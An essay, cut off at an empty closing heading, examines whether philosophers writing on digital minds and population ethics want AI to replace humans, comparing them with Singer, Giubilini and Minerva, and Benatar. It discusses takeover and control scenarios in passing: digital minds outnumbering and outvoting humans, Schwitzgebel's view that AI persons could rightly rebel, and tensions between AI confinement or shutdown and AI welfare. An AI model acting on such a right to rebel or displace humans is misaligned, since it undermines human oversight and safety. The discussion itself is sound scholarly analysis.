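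In the abstract of *A German Attack on Applied Ethics* (1992), Singer describes his opponents as a mixture of left-wing organisations, disability groups and conservative defenders of the sanctity of life. Some thought ideas like his were dangerous whether or not they were true, because of what had already happened in Germany when people judged some lives more worthy than others. Others, by Singer's account, thought his ethics was "mere camouflage" for a capitalist and fascist attempt to get rid of unproductive people.

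The warning about German history didn't depend on Singer's character, since a sincere and kind philosopher can spread a dangerous idea. The charge of camouflage was a claim about his character, and the evidence was against it. Singer had published his reasons in detail, he wanted parents to decide, and his concern with suffering extended to animals, which nobody could accuse him of using for political advantage. His family history doesn't prove he was free of prejudice against disabled people, but it makes sympathy with fascism an unlikely motive.

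Critics could still fairly attribute the conclusion to Singer and oppose him for it. They could also fairly call his proposal eugenic if they meant only that it would let parents select against disability. But when they suggested that he wanted to purify the population or hated disabled people, they attributed to him a motive that his argument didn't depend on and his writings didn't support.

In 2015 the philosopher Michael Schmidt-Salomon, of the humanist Giordano Bruno Stiftung, withdrew a speech in Peter Singer's honour because he disagreed with what Singer was saying about newborns, but he did not accuse Singer of a hidden motive. Schmidt-Salomon held that everyone, disabled or not, has a right to life and nobody has a duty to live. Disability activists went further that year and called for Singer to resign from Princeton, according to Why Evolution Is True's *Disability activists call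 for Peter Singer's resignation* (2015).

### Harriet McBryde Johnson at Princeton

Harriet McBryde Johnson was a disability-rights lawyer who had had a muscle-wasting disease since childhood. By Singer's reasoning, her parents might rightly have killed her at birth. In *Unspeakable Conversations*, Johnson (2003) introduces him as "the man who wants me dead", then immediately says that this is unfair. She explains that he wants to legalise the killing of certain babies who might grow up to be like her.

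Johnson objected mainly to Singer's assumption that disability makes people worse off. He asked her to imagine a disabled child on a beach, watching the others play, but she had been such a child and had enjoyed herself. She argued that whether a person has a disability doesn't predict how well their life will go, and that people are not interchangeable. She said that she and her non-disabled brother each had such an odd mixture of gifts and flaws that they couldn't be measured on one scale. If she was right about disability, Singer's calculation failed even on his own theory, because the second child's life might be no better.

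At dinner, a philosophy professor suggested that Johnson's objections to assisted suicide were only tactical, since they depended on present inequalities, and asked her to assume that there were none. "Why would we want to do that?" she replied. Philosophers set aside such facts to see what a principle implies, but Johnson was worried about what people would do with the principle while the inequalities remained. The same misunderstanding can arise over digital minds, when one side discusses an ideal transfer of resources and the other imagines the companies that would carry it out.

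Johnson came to think that Singer wanted to do good, in a misinformed and warped way. When her sister Beth called him a monster, Johnson replied that he wasn't exactly that, and Beth reminded her that there had been some very pleasant Nazis. After the phone call, Johnson continued the argument in her head. She imagined saying that Singer's ideas were not "old-fashioned hate", and Beth asking what difference his motive made, since the disabled people killed would be just as dead. She imagined protesting that it was only talk, and Beth answering that it was aimed at policy and that people were listening.

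Both sides of this imagined argument have a point. Singer's motive makes no difference to whether legislators should adopt his proposal, but it does matter to what we can truthfully say about him and how we might change his mind. Evidence that disabled people live well is a reason to reconsider for someone who wants to prevent unhappiness, but not for someone who hates disabled people. Singer has not entirely reconsidered. *Bioethicist Peter Singer doubles down on infanticide*, published by the anti-abortion organisation Live Action, quotes a later interview in which he still thinks that parents of some severely disabled infants should have the option of ending the infant's life.

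Johnson had another reason for refusing to call Singer a monster. Most people she knew, including members of her family, also assumed that disabled lives were worse, and Singer was only unusually willing to follow that assumption to its conclusion. If believing it made him a monster, they were monsters too. Critics of the digital-minds literature face a similar problem, because many people who have never heard of longtermism think that happiness matters wherever it occurs and that more of it is better.

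### Can a practice insult people without anyone meaning to?

Johnson believed that mixed-race babies were about as hard to place for adoption as disabled ones, and in their correspondence she asked Singer whether a law that let parents kill mixed-race babies wouldn't endorse racial prejudice. Singer agreed that it would be horrible, but said that a preference based on race was unreasonable, whereas disability did make people worse off. Johnson's question is about what the law would express, so its force doesn't depend on whether any particular parent is racist.

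The disability-studies scholar Adrienne Asch and the bioethicist Erik Parens discussed a more general version of this idea in their work on prenatal testing in the late 1990s. According to the expressivist objection, testing for a disability in order to end the pregnancy sends people who already live with that disability the hurtful message that a single trait outweighs everything else their lives might contain. Asch distinguished between a woman who doesn't want any child now and a woman who wants a child, but not this one. Only the second is judging what sort of child is welcome. Even if she is thinking only of her own family, the practice may still be demeaning.

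In defense of testing, the philosopher James Lindemann Nelson doubted that a decision to end a pregnancy can carry a definite message, since women make it for many different reasons and no convention fixes its meaning. A couple who end a pregnancy because they already have three children aren't insulting everyone who was a fourth child. Asch's supporters can respond that disabled people, unlike fourth children, have had to fight for access to schools and buses, and that how people have been treated affects the message they hear.

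Another answer distinguishes disliking a condition from looking down on the people who have it. Women take folic acid in pregnancy to prevent spina bifida, and nobody regards this as an insult to people with spina bifida. But the comparison misses Asch's objection, because folic acid improves a child's health, while selection decides which child will exist. Others accept that testing can be hurtful but argue that a woman's interest in deciding about her pregnancy outweighs the hurt. Parens and Asch wanted prospective parents to have better information about what life with a disability is like, and didn't call for a ban on testing.

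The expressivist objection lets critics of replacement fault a paper without claiming to know what its author secretly wants. They could say that the 120-to-1 calculation degrades human lives by treating them as an inefficient use of energy, whoever does the calculation and for whatever purpose. Nelson's answer applies here too. R. N. Smart described the painless destruction of humanity to discredit a theory, and it would be absurd to find contempt for humanity in his example. Shiller's invitation to "step out of the way" is easier to read as a judgement on human lives.

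Another difference is that most people who design and use prenatal tests don't have the disabilities they test for, whereas people who write about replacing humans are human. Contempt for an outside group is therefore a less likely explanation for the writers' views, although those who expect to be uploaded might not count themselves among the humans being replaced.

### "After-birth abortion"

In February 2012 the *Journal of Medical Ethics* published "After-birth abortion: why should the baby live?" by the philosophers Alberto Giubilini and Francesca Minerva. They argued that newborns, like foetuses, are not yet persons in the morally important sense, that being a potential person doesn't give anyone a right to life, and that adoption isn't always in the interests of the people involved. They concluded that killing a newborn should be permissible in all cases where abortion would be, even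 if the baby is healthy.

Philosophers were used to such arguments. Baranová (2025), in *Infanticide in bioethics*, names Michael Tooley and Jeff McMahan among those whose views support Singer's, and Tooley had written about the subject in the 1970s. The general public was unfamiliar with these arguments, and Giubilini and Minerva received death threats. Within about a week they published an open letter. They explained that they had written for other bioethicists, that the article was an exercise in logic of the form "if X, then Y", and that they had never meant to suggest that killing newborns should become legal.

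Giubilini and Minerva's letter is a good answer to anyone who thought they were drafting a law or hoped that babies would die, but it is a poor description of their article. They had argued both that X was true and that if X, then Y, so they had asserted Y. They accepted that killing a healthy newborn could be morally permissible, and their critics were right to say so. But calling an act permissible is very different from recommending it. Most people, for example, think that divorce is permissible but don't want their friends to get divorced.

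Readers could also use the argument in the opposite direction. Someone sure that killing a healthy baby is wrong might conclude that abortion is wrong too, or look for a moral difference between a foetus and a newborn that Giubilini and Minerva had missed. The journal continued the discussion in 2013 with an editorial by Singer, *Discussing infanticide*.

The lesson for anyone who writes about digital minds is to make clear in the original paper which premises they believe. They can later say that their case for replacement was only conditional if they presented its premises as assumptions or as part of a theory they were examining, but not if they argued for every premise.

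### Extinction without killing

The South African philosopher David Benatar openly thinks it would be better if humans died out. He argues from an asymmetry between pain and pleasure. When a person exists, their pain is bad and their pleasure is good. When nobody exists, he says, the absence of pain is good even though nobody enjoys it, but the absence of pleasure isn't bad, because nobody misses it. A person who is never created therefore avoids something bad and loses nothing. Benatar concludes that coming into existence is always a harm and that we shouldn't have children, a position called antinatalism.

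If everybody followed Benatar's view that it is wrong to have children, humanity would come to an end. Benatar accepts this, but Torres reports that he distinguishes a "dying-extinction", which is roughly one that people choose, from a "killing-extinction", and finds only the first morally acceptable. He even thinks it could be justifiable to create a few more people so that the population shrank gradually, because the last people might otherwise have miserable lives. He also holds that a life not worth starting may still be worth continuing, so his view doesn't imply that people already alive would be better off dead. Benatar therefore does want humanity to end, and tries to bring this about by persuading people not to have children, but it is false to say that he wants to kill us.

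On 17 May 2025 a car bomb exploded outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, injuring four people and killing Guy Edward Bartkus, whom the FBI identified as the bomber. The FBI called the attack an act of terrorism. In June the US Department of Justice charged a second man, Daniel Park, with supplying chemicals for explosives. The department attributed the attack to a mixture of antinatalism and "pro-mortalism", which it explained as the belief that nobody should be born without their consent and that non-existence is best. Park died in custody later that month, so the case against him was never tried.

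The official account gives no reason to think that Benatar wanted anything like the bombing, and his theory forbids it. But the bombing weakens the assumption that people never act on such ideas. Ethicists who study an extreme conclusion may be harmless, but a reader may still discard the part that rules out violence and treat a related belief as a reason for it. That gives authors a reason to state the limits of their theories prominently, and the police a reason to watch groups that praise attacks, but it isn't evidence of what other believers want.

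### Torres on people who favour extinction

Torres rejects the image of pro-extinctionists like Benatar as would-be mass murderers, saying in the academic article on superintelligence and extinction that almost none of them have advocated killing everyone. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, for instance, wants people to stop having children and has the motto "May we live long and die out". The Gaia Liberation Front does urge radicals to exterminate humanity with engineered diseases, but Torres calls such groups fringe and unrepresentative.

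Torres is equally careful about the nineteenth-century philosopher Eduard von Hartmann, who thought existence was so full of suffering that we should eventually end all life in the universe. Von Hartmann never specified a method, and Torres says so without guessing at one.

Torres identifies, with some qualifications, as an equivalence theorist, someone who thinks human extinction is bad only insofar as dying out causes suffering or cuts lives short. On this view, our disappearance would not be bad at all if everyone freely decided not to have children. Torres is not a pro-extinctionist, but is "somewhat sympathetic" to three arguments for pro-extinctionism, based on the nature of existence, the amount of misery in the world today, and the damage humans do to other living things. Torres is also drawn to a view they call humanism, on which our disappearance would be a further loss, and thinks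 extinction through a catastrophe would be so terrible that we should try hard to prevent it.

Torres thinks that voluntary extinction wouldn't be bad, believes that the world is a "waking nightmare", has sympathy with every main argument for getting rid of humans, and says they oppose extinction only because of how we might die. A hostile reader would be foolish to conclude from these opinions that Torres secretly hopes for the end of humanity, because Torres has said what they believe and why, and each opinion is compatible with wanting people to live.

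Torres doesn't always read transhumanists and longtermists this way. When Dario Amodei wrote that uploads might someday help humanity transcend its physical limits, Torres added the ultimate goal in brackets. The rule Torres followed with von Hartmann would have meant reporting Amodei's hope without adding a goal.

Torres could reply that antinatalists have very little power and mostly rely on persuasion, whereas the people who hope for posthumans include the heads of companies that are trying to build superintelligence. Nobody expects these companies to ask eight billion people for consent. This is a good reason to worry more about the companies than about Benatar, but Torres should require as much evidence for the claim that the companies' leaders want biological humans to disappear as for the claim that an antinatalist wants to kill people.

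### Comparing the cases

| Case | Did the theory imply the result? | Did the holder accept it? | Did the holder seek it? | What did others do with it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popper and painless destruction | Yes, if reducing suffering is the only principle | No, and he had other principles | No | Used it to refute negative utilitarianism, and sometimes to portray its supporters as fanatics |
| Ordinary utilitarians and killing to replace everyone | Yes, if the new beings raise the total | Mostly unknown; Tännsjö welcomes replacement but has not, to Knutsson's knowledge, defended the killing | No known case | Largely ignored it until Knutsson used it to defend negative utilitarianism |
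| Singer and disabled newborns | Yes, given his view of persons and of disability | Yes | Yes, as an option for parents | Cancelled his lectures, attacked him and accused him of fascism; Johnson challenged his premises |
| Giubilini and Minerva on newborns | Yes, if newborns are not persons | Yes, as morally permissible | No, by their own account | Sent death threats |
| Benatar and human extinction | Yes, if people stop having children | Yes, by voluntary means only | Yes, by persuasion | Bartkus, according to US officials, attacked a clinic out of related beliefs |

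The digital-minds dispute most resembles the argument about killing everyone and replacing them. Knutsson's example already included sentient machines, and the 120-to-1 calculation is much the same argument, but about energy use rather than killing. In both, the conclusion follows from a well-known theory that many people hold without having said whether they accept the conclusion. Singer's case differs, despite the similarly angry accusations, because he was defending a practice that hospitals could have adopted immediately. Shiller is closer to Benatar, since both recommend that humanity come to an end but neither would force anyone to take part.

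One difference from 1958 supports the critics. Smart remarked that his world-destroying weapon was less fanciful than it would once have seemed, and by then several governments had hydrogen bombs or were building them, but none of them was interested in negative utilitarianism. Some of the people now trying to build superintelligence, however, have read the arguments for posthuman successors and like the idea.

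## What digital-minds researchers have written about the future of humans

Popper, Singer and Benatar had all published their views, so their accusers could have checked them. Digital-minds researchers have also written about what should happen to humans, but a writer can make a field look harmless or sinister by choosing whom to quote.

The list has to include Shulman and Bostrom, because they wrote the sentence about letting humanity perish. Lucius Caviola, who ran the survey of expert forecasts with Bradford Saad, has written about how digital minds might replace us. Jeff Sebo, Robert Long, Jonathan Birch and Eric Schwitzgebel are philosophers known for their work on whether AI systems could matter morally, and would belong on a short list of the field whatever they thought about human survival. Derek Shiller belongs on it too, although he is the critics' best example. These eight are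 prominent and easy to find, so we can't infer from their writings how common any view is among researchers who have published less.

### A compromise that keeps humans

Shulman and Bostrom begin their 2020 paper by warning that failing to respect the interests of digital minds could produce "a moral catastrophe", but that "a naive way of respecting them could be disastrous for humanity".

The disaster they describe could happen without violence and without anyone being a utilitarian. Suppose a government pays everyone an equal basic income because AI has taken their jobs, and digital minds qualify for it too. Digital minds can copy themselves quickly, so the money must be divided among more and more recipients. The payment soon falls below what a human needs to stay alive, though it may still cover a digital mind's running costs. If the government instead spends the money where it does the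 most good, it will buy a year of life for a digital mind rather than a day for a human. Digital minds would also have most of the votes, which would give them control of taxes and property law.

Most people already accept equal benefits, equal votes and the freedom to have children. Shulman and Bostrom argue that these principles could ruin humans if we applied them unchanged to beings that can copy themselves. Someone who secretly hoped to see humans replaced would have had reason to leave this warning out.

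Shulman and Bostrom suggest limits on digital reproduction, and defend them by imagining that humans could have a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a biochemical reactor. Any society with a welfare system would soon restrict this, perhaps by making parents pay a deposit large enough to support each child. If people could duplicate themselves, the law might make them share their votes with their copies. Shulman and Bostrom think that if we would accept such rules for humans, we may apply similar ones to digital minds without discriminating against them.

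Rules are useful only if somebody upholds them once humans are a small minority. So Shulman and Bostrom consider creating a large majority of happy digital minds who want to preserve the rights of humans. They compare this with how societies already protect minorities that are expensive to support, "such as the elderly, the disabled, the white rhinos, and the British Royal Family". They raise the objection that designing minds to agree with us resembles engineering obedient children. They answer, without claiming to settle the matter, that programmers have to give a machine some preferences anyway, and that a digital mind might hold these without the guilt or inner conflict that an engineered child might feel.

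They themselves favour creating digital minds together with "the preservation of a greatly flourishing human population". They also discuss what to do if we don't know which theory of population ethics is true. One answer is to spend everything on digital minds, even if we think this is unlikely to be the best use of resources. The other, which they find more plausible, is to set aside something for existing humans, even if we think digital minds would probably make better use of it all.

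Critics can still object to the reasons Shulman and Bostrom give for the human share. They defend it as insurance against moral error, as respect for people with other values, as a way to avoid conflict, or "simply as a matter of realpolitik". They call it a wise compromise "whether or not it is optimal at the level of fundamental moral theory". They don't say that the survival of our species matters for its own sake. They call humans the "legacy" population, in quotation marks, using a programmer's word for old software that is still in use. They state in their own voice that total wellbeing would be much greater in a world populated by digital minds "rather than life as we know it".

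Shulman and Bostrom's compromise is good evidence that they don't aim at replacement, but weaker evidence about which world they would prefer if nothing stood in the way. A government may sign a border treaty to avoid a war and still think it has the better claim to the land. Shulman and Bostrom wrote their proposal three years before Torres and Gebru coined the acronym TESCREAL, so they can't have designed it to answer that charge.

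### Propositions without a signature

Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, discuss in more detail how humans and digital minds might live together. They seek a framework for "harmonious coexistence" and offer a long list of short claims "very tentatively", saying they aren't ready to endorse them confidently or "officially". Critics and defenders therefore can't treat any single item, including the protections for humans, as a firm statement of their views.

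Several of these protections concern how much humans should get. Bostrom and Shulman propose three minimums: everybody should have access to at least "a fantastically good life", everybody should have at least one quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe, and the humans alive at the time should together control a significant fraction of all resources, for example 10%. They say that the case for each is plausible, but weaker than the case for the one before.

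A quadrillionth each for 8 billion people adds up to 0.0008% of the total, and the 10% share is 12,500 times that. But the universe is so large that even a quadrillionth of what we could reach would probably contain more than a million stars. Even the weakest of these guarantees would let people live very well, if digital minds honoured it.

Bostrom and Shulman worry that humans might not remain secure alongside much faster digital minds. Human societies suffer wars, revolutions and seizures of property every few generations. To use invented figures, if digital society ran a thousand times faster than ours and had one such upheaval in each century of its own time, humans would experience ten a year, or about 800 in an 80-year life, and would probably lose everything in one of them. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that human security would require "ultra-stable peace". They suggest that "treaty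 bots", AIs built to enforce an agreement, might help to protect minority rights. They also say we should prefer to create minds whose wishes don't conflict strongly with those of the existing population, and avoid making too many permanent choices early.

Bostrom and Shulman propose that "superintelligent digital minds should be brought into existence", allowed to thrive, and given a major role in shaping the future. Of their propositions, this one helps the critics most. It is unconditional, and it rules out a permanent ban on superintelligence. Torres regards refusing such a ban as typical of the people accused of favouring human extinction, and in this respect the description fits Bostrom and Shulman.

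But playing a major role in the future can leave room for others, and the same list includes reserving part of the universe for humans. Bostrom and Shulman also observe that, on the total view, it doesn't matter where or when happiness occurs. A society that gave the view some influence could therefore apply it mainly to distant galaxies in the far future. Even a committed utilitarian would then have little reason to compete with humans for the Earth.

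A harder problem is what Bostrom and Shulman count as survival. They say that an accurate emulation of a human brain could be conscious, and that a person who became one would have survived, much as people survive a coma. They want everyone to be guaranteed a good life that includes the option of "posthuman" development. If every human chose to upload and no biological humans remained, they could say that nobody had died. Humans would still have been replaced, and Torres is right that a reader could easily miss this. But nothing in the list requires anyone to upload, and offering people that option is different from hoping that they all take it.

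Bostrom and Shulman also wanted researchers to focus for the time being on building up the field and winning the sympathy of important people in AI, "not on stirring up public controversy". The advice was about how to treat AI systems, not how to dispose of humans, and they published it on Bostrom's own website, though a suspicious reader could see it as a description of quiet lobbying.

### Could humans choose to be replaced?

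Caviola has considered how humans might lose their place without a war or a programming error. He distinguishes digital minds that are content to serve us from those that want to run their own lives. People might create the independent kind because they want a copy of a dead parent, a digital version of themselves, or a friend who isn't merely obedient. Some might do so because they think it is wrong to make a being that enjoys servitude.

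People might come to feel that such minds, once created, deserve wages, property and the vote. Judges might grant some of these rights before any parliament had discussed them, and the rights would be hard to take back. Digital minds might then outnumber us and control most of the economy. Caviola is unsure about the economics, because minds that are cheap to copy would also compete with one another. Their wages could fall to the price of electricity and hardware, leaving most of them poor and with little bargaining power.

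If digital minds came to dominate, they might decide that humans were too expensive to support, even if they shared our values. Caviola compares this to a group of people who could live well only if the rest of us spent a trillion dollars on them. He thinks we would help up to a point, but in some circumstances might prefer to let the group come to a humane end. He says explicitly that he isn't recommending this.

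Harriet McBryde Johnson would have recognised the example and asked why anyone should accept it. Many people think that the expense of keeping a community alive could justify spending less on it, but not planning for a future without it. If digital minds had our values, some of them would think so too. Caviola allows that they might keep us out of gratitude, or as people look after their grandparents, or because they found us interesting, as we might find a living mammoth. Digital minds would also have little reason to object to us if we used only a tiny part of their resources.

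Caviola asks whether replacement would be bad and answers that it depends on your values. He refers the reader to Shiller's paper and says that most people today would probably find the prospect unsettling or abhorrent, but he doesn't give his own view. Critics can fairly point to this omission, because he raised the question himself and so didn't overlook it.

Caviola then spends much of his effort on ways to avoid replacement. People who are worried could try to restrict or ban the creation of independent digital minds, though he expects strong opposition. If such minds are coming anyway, we could try to give them values other than efficiency. He also suggests separate jurisdictions, in which humans would govern the Earth and digital minds would govern the rest of the reachable universe. Digital minds could visit and do business here but not vote. He admits that much stronger digital minds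 might eventually lose patience with how wastefully we used our planet. Someone who wanted humans to disappear could have written the earlier part of the essay, but would have had less reason to add these suggestions. Caviola leaves the question of replacement open, but he offers more help to people who want humans to stay than to people who don't.

### Sebo, Long, Birch and Schwitzgebel

Of these four, Sebo has come closest to the arithmetic that troubles the critics. In 2023 he wrote about what he calls the "rebugnant conclusion", that utilitarianism may imply that we should put insects, microbes or simple AI systems before humans if they are numerous enough and each has a little welfare. He doesn't think this refutes utilitarianism, though he thinks we have practical reasons to keep looking after ourselves. In his 2025 book *The Moral Circle*, he argues against assuming that humans should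 always come first.

Torres could reasonably ask Sebo how far he would take this. Someone who says that humans shouldn't always have priority has given up one common reason for resisting replacement. But he hasn't said that humans should be replaced, just as parents who deny that their eldest child always comes first needn't want to be rid of her.

Long and Sebo, with their colleague Toni Sims, later examined whether efforts to make AI safe for humans conflict with efforts to treat AI well. Safety researchers may want to confine an AI system, deceive it, watch it constantly or shut it down, all of which would raise moral questions if done to a human. Long, Sebo and Sims concluded that the two efforts are in moderately strong tension. They want researchers to look for measures that protect both humans and AI, and to prepare for cases where none exist. Their question would make little sense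 if human safety didn't matter to them. But they were writing about how to manage AI systems, and a person could agree with them completely and still hold almost any view about the distant future.

Birch is best known for *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), a book about how to treat beings when we aren't sure whether they can feel. He proposes that panels of ordinary citizens help decide which precautions are proportionate. This gives humans the final say for now, and his proposals don't depend on adding up wellbeing across the universe. If he doesn't discuss whether machines should replace humans, critics can't infer much from that, because nothing in his framework implies that they should. Critics can infer more when someone who defends the total view doesn't discuss replacement.

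In an interview with the Iranian news site Young Journalists Club, *اریک شویتزگبل، فیلسوف و استاد دانشگاه کالیفرنیا میگوید*, Schwitzgebel says that if we don't want to share the world with beings who deserve equal consideration but have different values, we shouldn't build them. He would have us stop short of AI persons and make only machines that we can treat as tools. If we build AI persons anyway, he thinks they could have a right to rebel against oppression under roughly the same conditions as a human. He accepts that this might make humans less safe, and says that morality sometimes requires sacrifice.

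Schwitzgebel also wrote the blog post in which he said a superintelligence might be our worthy descendant. So he holds one of the attitudes Torres complains about, that not everything worth preserving in humanity has to be biological. Yet if everyone followed his advice to stop, no AI persons would exist to replace us.

### Bostrom on posthumans and the risk of extinction

Bostrom has been writing about these subjects for longer than the others, so critics have more of his work to choose from. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), he wrote that a superintelligence might become unstoppable, and that it was therefore "crucial" to give it "human-friendly motivations". Two years later he defended the dignity of posthumans against writers who think that enhancing people would degrade them. In 2008 he published the essay "Why I Want to be a Posthuman when I Grow Up".

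Bostrom is open about his enthusiasm for posthumans, which he expressed in the title of a paper. Torres says that most people in the movement want posthumans to be "extensions of us", and this describes Bostrom well. But the title doesn't support Torres's further claim that they want posthumans to usurp our species, because someone who hopes to become posthuman may be content for other people to remain as they are.

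Bostrom's 2026 working paper on when to develop superintelligence has attracted more attention. According to Exame's *‘Todos morrem mesmo’* (2026), he thinks the familiar comparison with Russian roulette is misleading, because people who don't play are safe. He compares humanity to a patient with a fatal heart condition who is offered a very dangerous operation. Without it, the patient will certainly die, though perhaps not soon.

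The calculation starts from the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties, which IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* gives as about 0.07% a year. If medicine developed by a superintelligence kept everyone's risk at that level, people would live about 1,400 more years on average (1/0.0007). If superintelligence kills someone at once with probability *p*, and otherwise gives him those 1,400 years, his expected remaining lifespan is 1,400 × (1 − *p*) years. For someone who could otherwise expect 40 more years, this is a gain as long as *p* is below about 97%, the limit that Exame reports from the paper.

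Futurism's *Man Behind Simulation Hypothesis Warns That Extinction of Humanity Is a Risk* presents Bostrom as arguing that advanced AI is worth the danger. The headline adds that we "have to take" the risk, which is stronger than what Bostrom concludes. According to Exame, he is mainly interested in the best time to launch a superintelligence, and he doesn't recommend doing it immediately. In his models, the best course under some assumptions is to move quickly until the technology is nearly ready, then pause to make it safer.

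The calculation treats the end of humanity as no worse than the deaths of the people alive at the time. When Steven Levy of Wired pointed out that after an extinction nobody else would be born, Bostrom replied that he had "obviously been very concerned with that", but that this paper asked what would be best for people who exist now. The calculation also leaves out the welfare of digital minds.

A critic could call this indifference to the species, and within the paper it is. But the same restriction removes the usual reason for replacing us, since a superintelligence full of happy digital minds counts for nothing unless it helps living humans. If Bostrom wanted to hand the world to digital minds, this would be an odd way to argue for it, although he might still welcome the faster progress. The paper suggests that he hopes humans will live for centuries. Peter Thiel's interview raised the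 question of whether they would still be human after so much medical improvement.

In another interview, Watson's *L'humain pourrait tirer profit de l'IA pendant des milliers d'années*, Bostrom says the alignment problem is far from solved and the risk is still considerable. He wants everyone to share in the benefits of AI and hopes future generations will enjoy them for thousands of years. The word "generations" suggests people with children, though someone who uses "humanity" broadly could also use "generations" for uploads.

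Bostrom also appeared on The New York Times podcast *Interesting Times* on 1 October 2026. Torres cites the appearance as an example of journalists giving the movement a platform, and complains that many of them know little about its worldview. That complaint is about the journalists, and a podcast invitation is not evidence of whether the guest wants humans replaced.

### Sorting the statements

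The table separates what each author says a theory could imply from the author's own position on replacement. "Leaves it open" means the author takes no side on replacement in the work listed.

| Author and work | Says that a theory could favour digital minds over humans? | Position on replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom, 2020 | Yes | Rejects it in favour of a compromise |
| Bostrom and Shulman, 2023 | Yes | Rejects it, tentatively |
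| Bostrom on the timing of superintelligence, 2026 | No | Leaves it open |
| Caviola on independent digital minds | Yes | Leaves it open |
| Sebo on the "rebugnant conclusion", 2023 | Yes, about priority rather than survival | Leaves it open |
| Long, Sebo and Sims on safety and welfare, 2025 | No | Leaves it open |
| Birch on sentience, 2024 | No | Leaves it open |
| Schwitzgebel, interview and blog | No | Leaves it open, but would rather nobody built AI persons |
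| Shiller, 2017 | Yes | Endorses it, if it is peaceful |

Of these researchers, only Shiller endorses replacing humans. The sentence that critics quote most readily, about letting humanity perish, comes from two researchers who go on to argue for keeping humans. The claim that a theory's implications reveal what its holders want therefore fails for the people who stated this implication most clearly.

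This helps the defenders less than it seems to, because the most common entry is "leaves it open", and nobody on the list says without qualification that replacing humans would be wrong. Most of these authors were writing about something else, but Caviola was writing about this question and Sebo about a closely related one. Researchers who want the public to trust them could easily write one plain sentence about whether they think biological humans should continue to exist, and few of them have.

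### Drafts, letters and later decisions

Even a plain sentence would be limited evidence of what a philosopher wants, because philosophers write for referees and editors, and a joint paper contains what both authors agreed to. Shulman may care more or less than Bostrom does about the survival of the species, and their papers wouldn't show it.

Earlier drafts might show whether Bostrom and Shulman cared from the start about the guaranteed shares for humans. They first drafted their propositions in 2020, and they thank several dozen people for comments. If the shares were in the first version, that would be a sign that they did. If the shares appeared only after a colleague warned that the public would be horrified, critics would have a much better case than the finished text gives them. Private letters could also help, if someone published whole exchanges rather than the worst line from each.

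Later decisions would be even more informative. It is easy to promise humans a tenth of the universe while there are no digital minds to ask for it. Bostrom and Shulman have already said that limits on how fast digital minds may copy themselves are necessary. If a parliament one day debates such a limit, they would have to support it over the objections of beings who could explain, perhaps very movingly, what they would lose.

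## What digital-minds researchers work on and ask for

A person who wanted digital minds to replace humans could start working towards that before any existed. He could fund faster progress towards conscious machines, and lobby for laws that would let them own property, vote and copy themselves without limit. He would oppose any rule that reserved resources for humans. A person who feared that companies would mistreat digital minds would instead try to find out which systems can suffer, and ask companies to stop the worst treatment. If nobody knew how to treat such minds well, she would try to stop people from making them.

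Both people would study machine consciousness, want the public to take it seriously and ask for some legal protection for AI, so this work is poor evidence of what anyone wants. Support for delay is stronger evidence that someone doesn't want replacement, but it isn't conclusive, because a patient supporter of replacement might wait a few decades to make sure that our successors were happy.

### Finding out which systems can suffer

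Eleos AI Research works on AI welfare, or how well or badly things go for AI systems, if anything can go well or badly for them at all. Transformer's *It's time to take AI welfare seriously* describes an earlier report that Eleos helped to produce, which argued that some AI systems might soon matter morally and that we should start preparing. Eleos's *Research priorities for AI welfare* sets out five projects the organisation wants to pursue: choosing practical measures, finding ways for humans and AI systems to cooperate, using AI to help with the research, devising standard tests, and communicating credibly about the subject.

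The practical measures include watching models for signs of distress and letting them leave distressing conversations. Eleos prefers measures that also serve AI safety, the effort to prevent AI from harming people, because they would be worth having even if present systems feel nothing. This preference may be partly tactical, since AI companies are more likely to adopt measures that also protect their customers. But someone who didn't care whether humans survived would have little reason to choose projects this way.

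Much of the research could also weaken the case for protecting AI. Eleos thinks one of the easiest tests would be whether a model has consistent preferences. Its chief scientist offers to supervise work on when and why models' reported preferences differ from those their choices reveal, according to MATS's fellowship page *Dillon Plunkett (Eleos AI Research)*. If a model's reported preferences regularly differed from its choices, its requests would deserve less weight. Eleos has also evaluated a commercial model, Claude Mythos Preview, before its release, according to Eleos's *Research Scientist* job advertisement.

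The project on cooperation will worry critics more. Eleos AI Research asks whether a third party could go to court on an AI's behalf, and whether an AI could ever sue. It also suggests that public support for protecting AI interests would make human promises to AI more believable. The purpose is to give AI systems a reason to bargain with humans instead of resisting. Eleos warns that naive attempts at cooperation "could be pointless or even dangerous", and accepts that humans may need to constrain AI systems by force.

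Rethink Priorities, where Derek Shiller works, studies similar questions. Its November 2024 agenda describes a model its team was building to estimate how likely current AI systems are to be conscious (Rethink Priorities, 2024). Shiller later estimated how many digital minds there might be. Critics have good reason to look closely at his later work, because he endorsed replacement in 2017.

Shiller estimated that there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s. He made the estimate in two ways, by guessing how many people would adopt each possible use of digital minds and by separately projecting the supply of computer chips. He scores each system 1, 2 or 3 on each of his five observable traits, adds up the scores, and divides the square of the total by 225, the highest possible square. A system with a total of 10 therefore rates 44%, and one with a total of 7 rates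 22%. He squares the total because he thinks the traits matter more in combination, as when intelligence makes a system a more capable agent.

In his middle scenario, most digital minds are virtual friends, personal secretaries and characters in computer games. He expects their number to depend mainly on customer demand, because there will probably be enough computing power for most purposes. A virtual friend needs a human to befriend, so the number of such minds is tied to the number of humans. In the less likely scenarios, which have far more digital minds, most would be participants in simulations or replacements for office workers, and their number could keep growing even if the human population fell.

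This is a forecast of demand for products, and a regulator or a toy company could use it as easily as someone who hoped for replacement. Shiller chose traits that anyone can observe partly because they are relevant to two opposite worries, that people will ignore real minds and that they will mistake mindless systems for real minds. The forecast is therefore no evidence that he is trying to bring replacement about.

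*Why I'm working on AI welfare*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, ranks alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue goals that humans approve of, "substantially higher" in importance than AI welfare. It suggests that AI welfare should receive a low single-digit percentage of the money alignment gets. A person trying to hand the world to AI would hardly want to spend so much more on keeping it friendly to humans. On Torres's reading of alignment, though, the ranking is evidence only against wanting just any AI to replace us.

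### What Anthropic has done for its models

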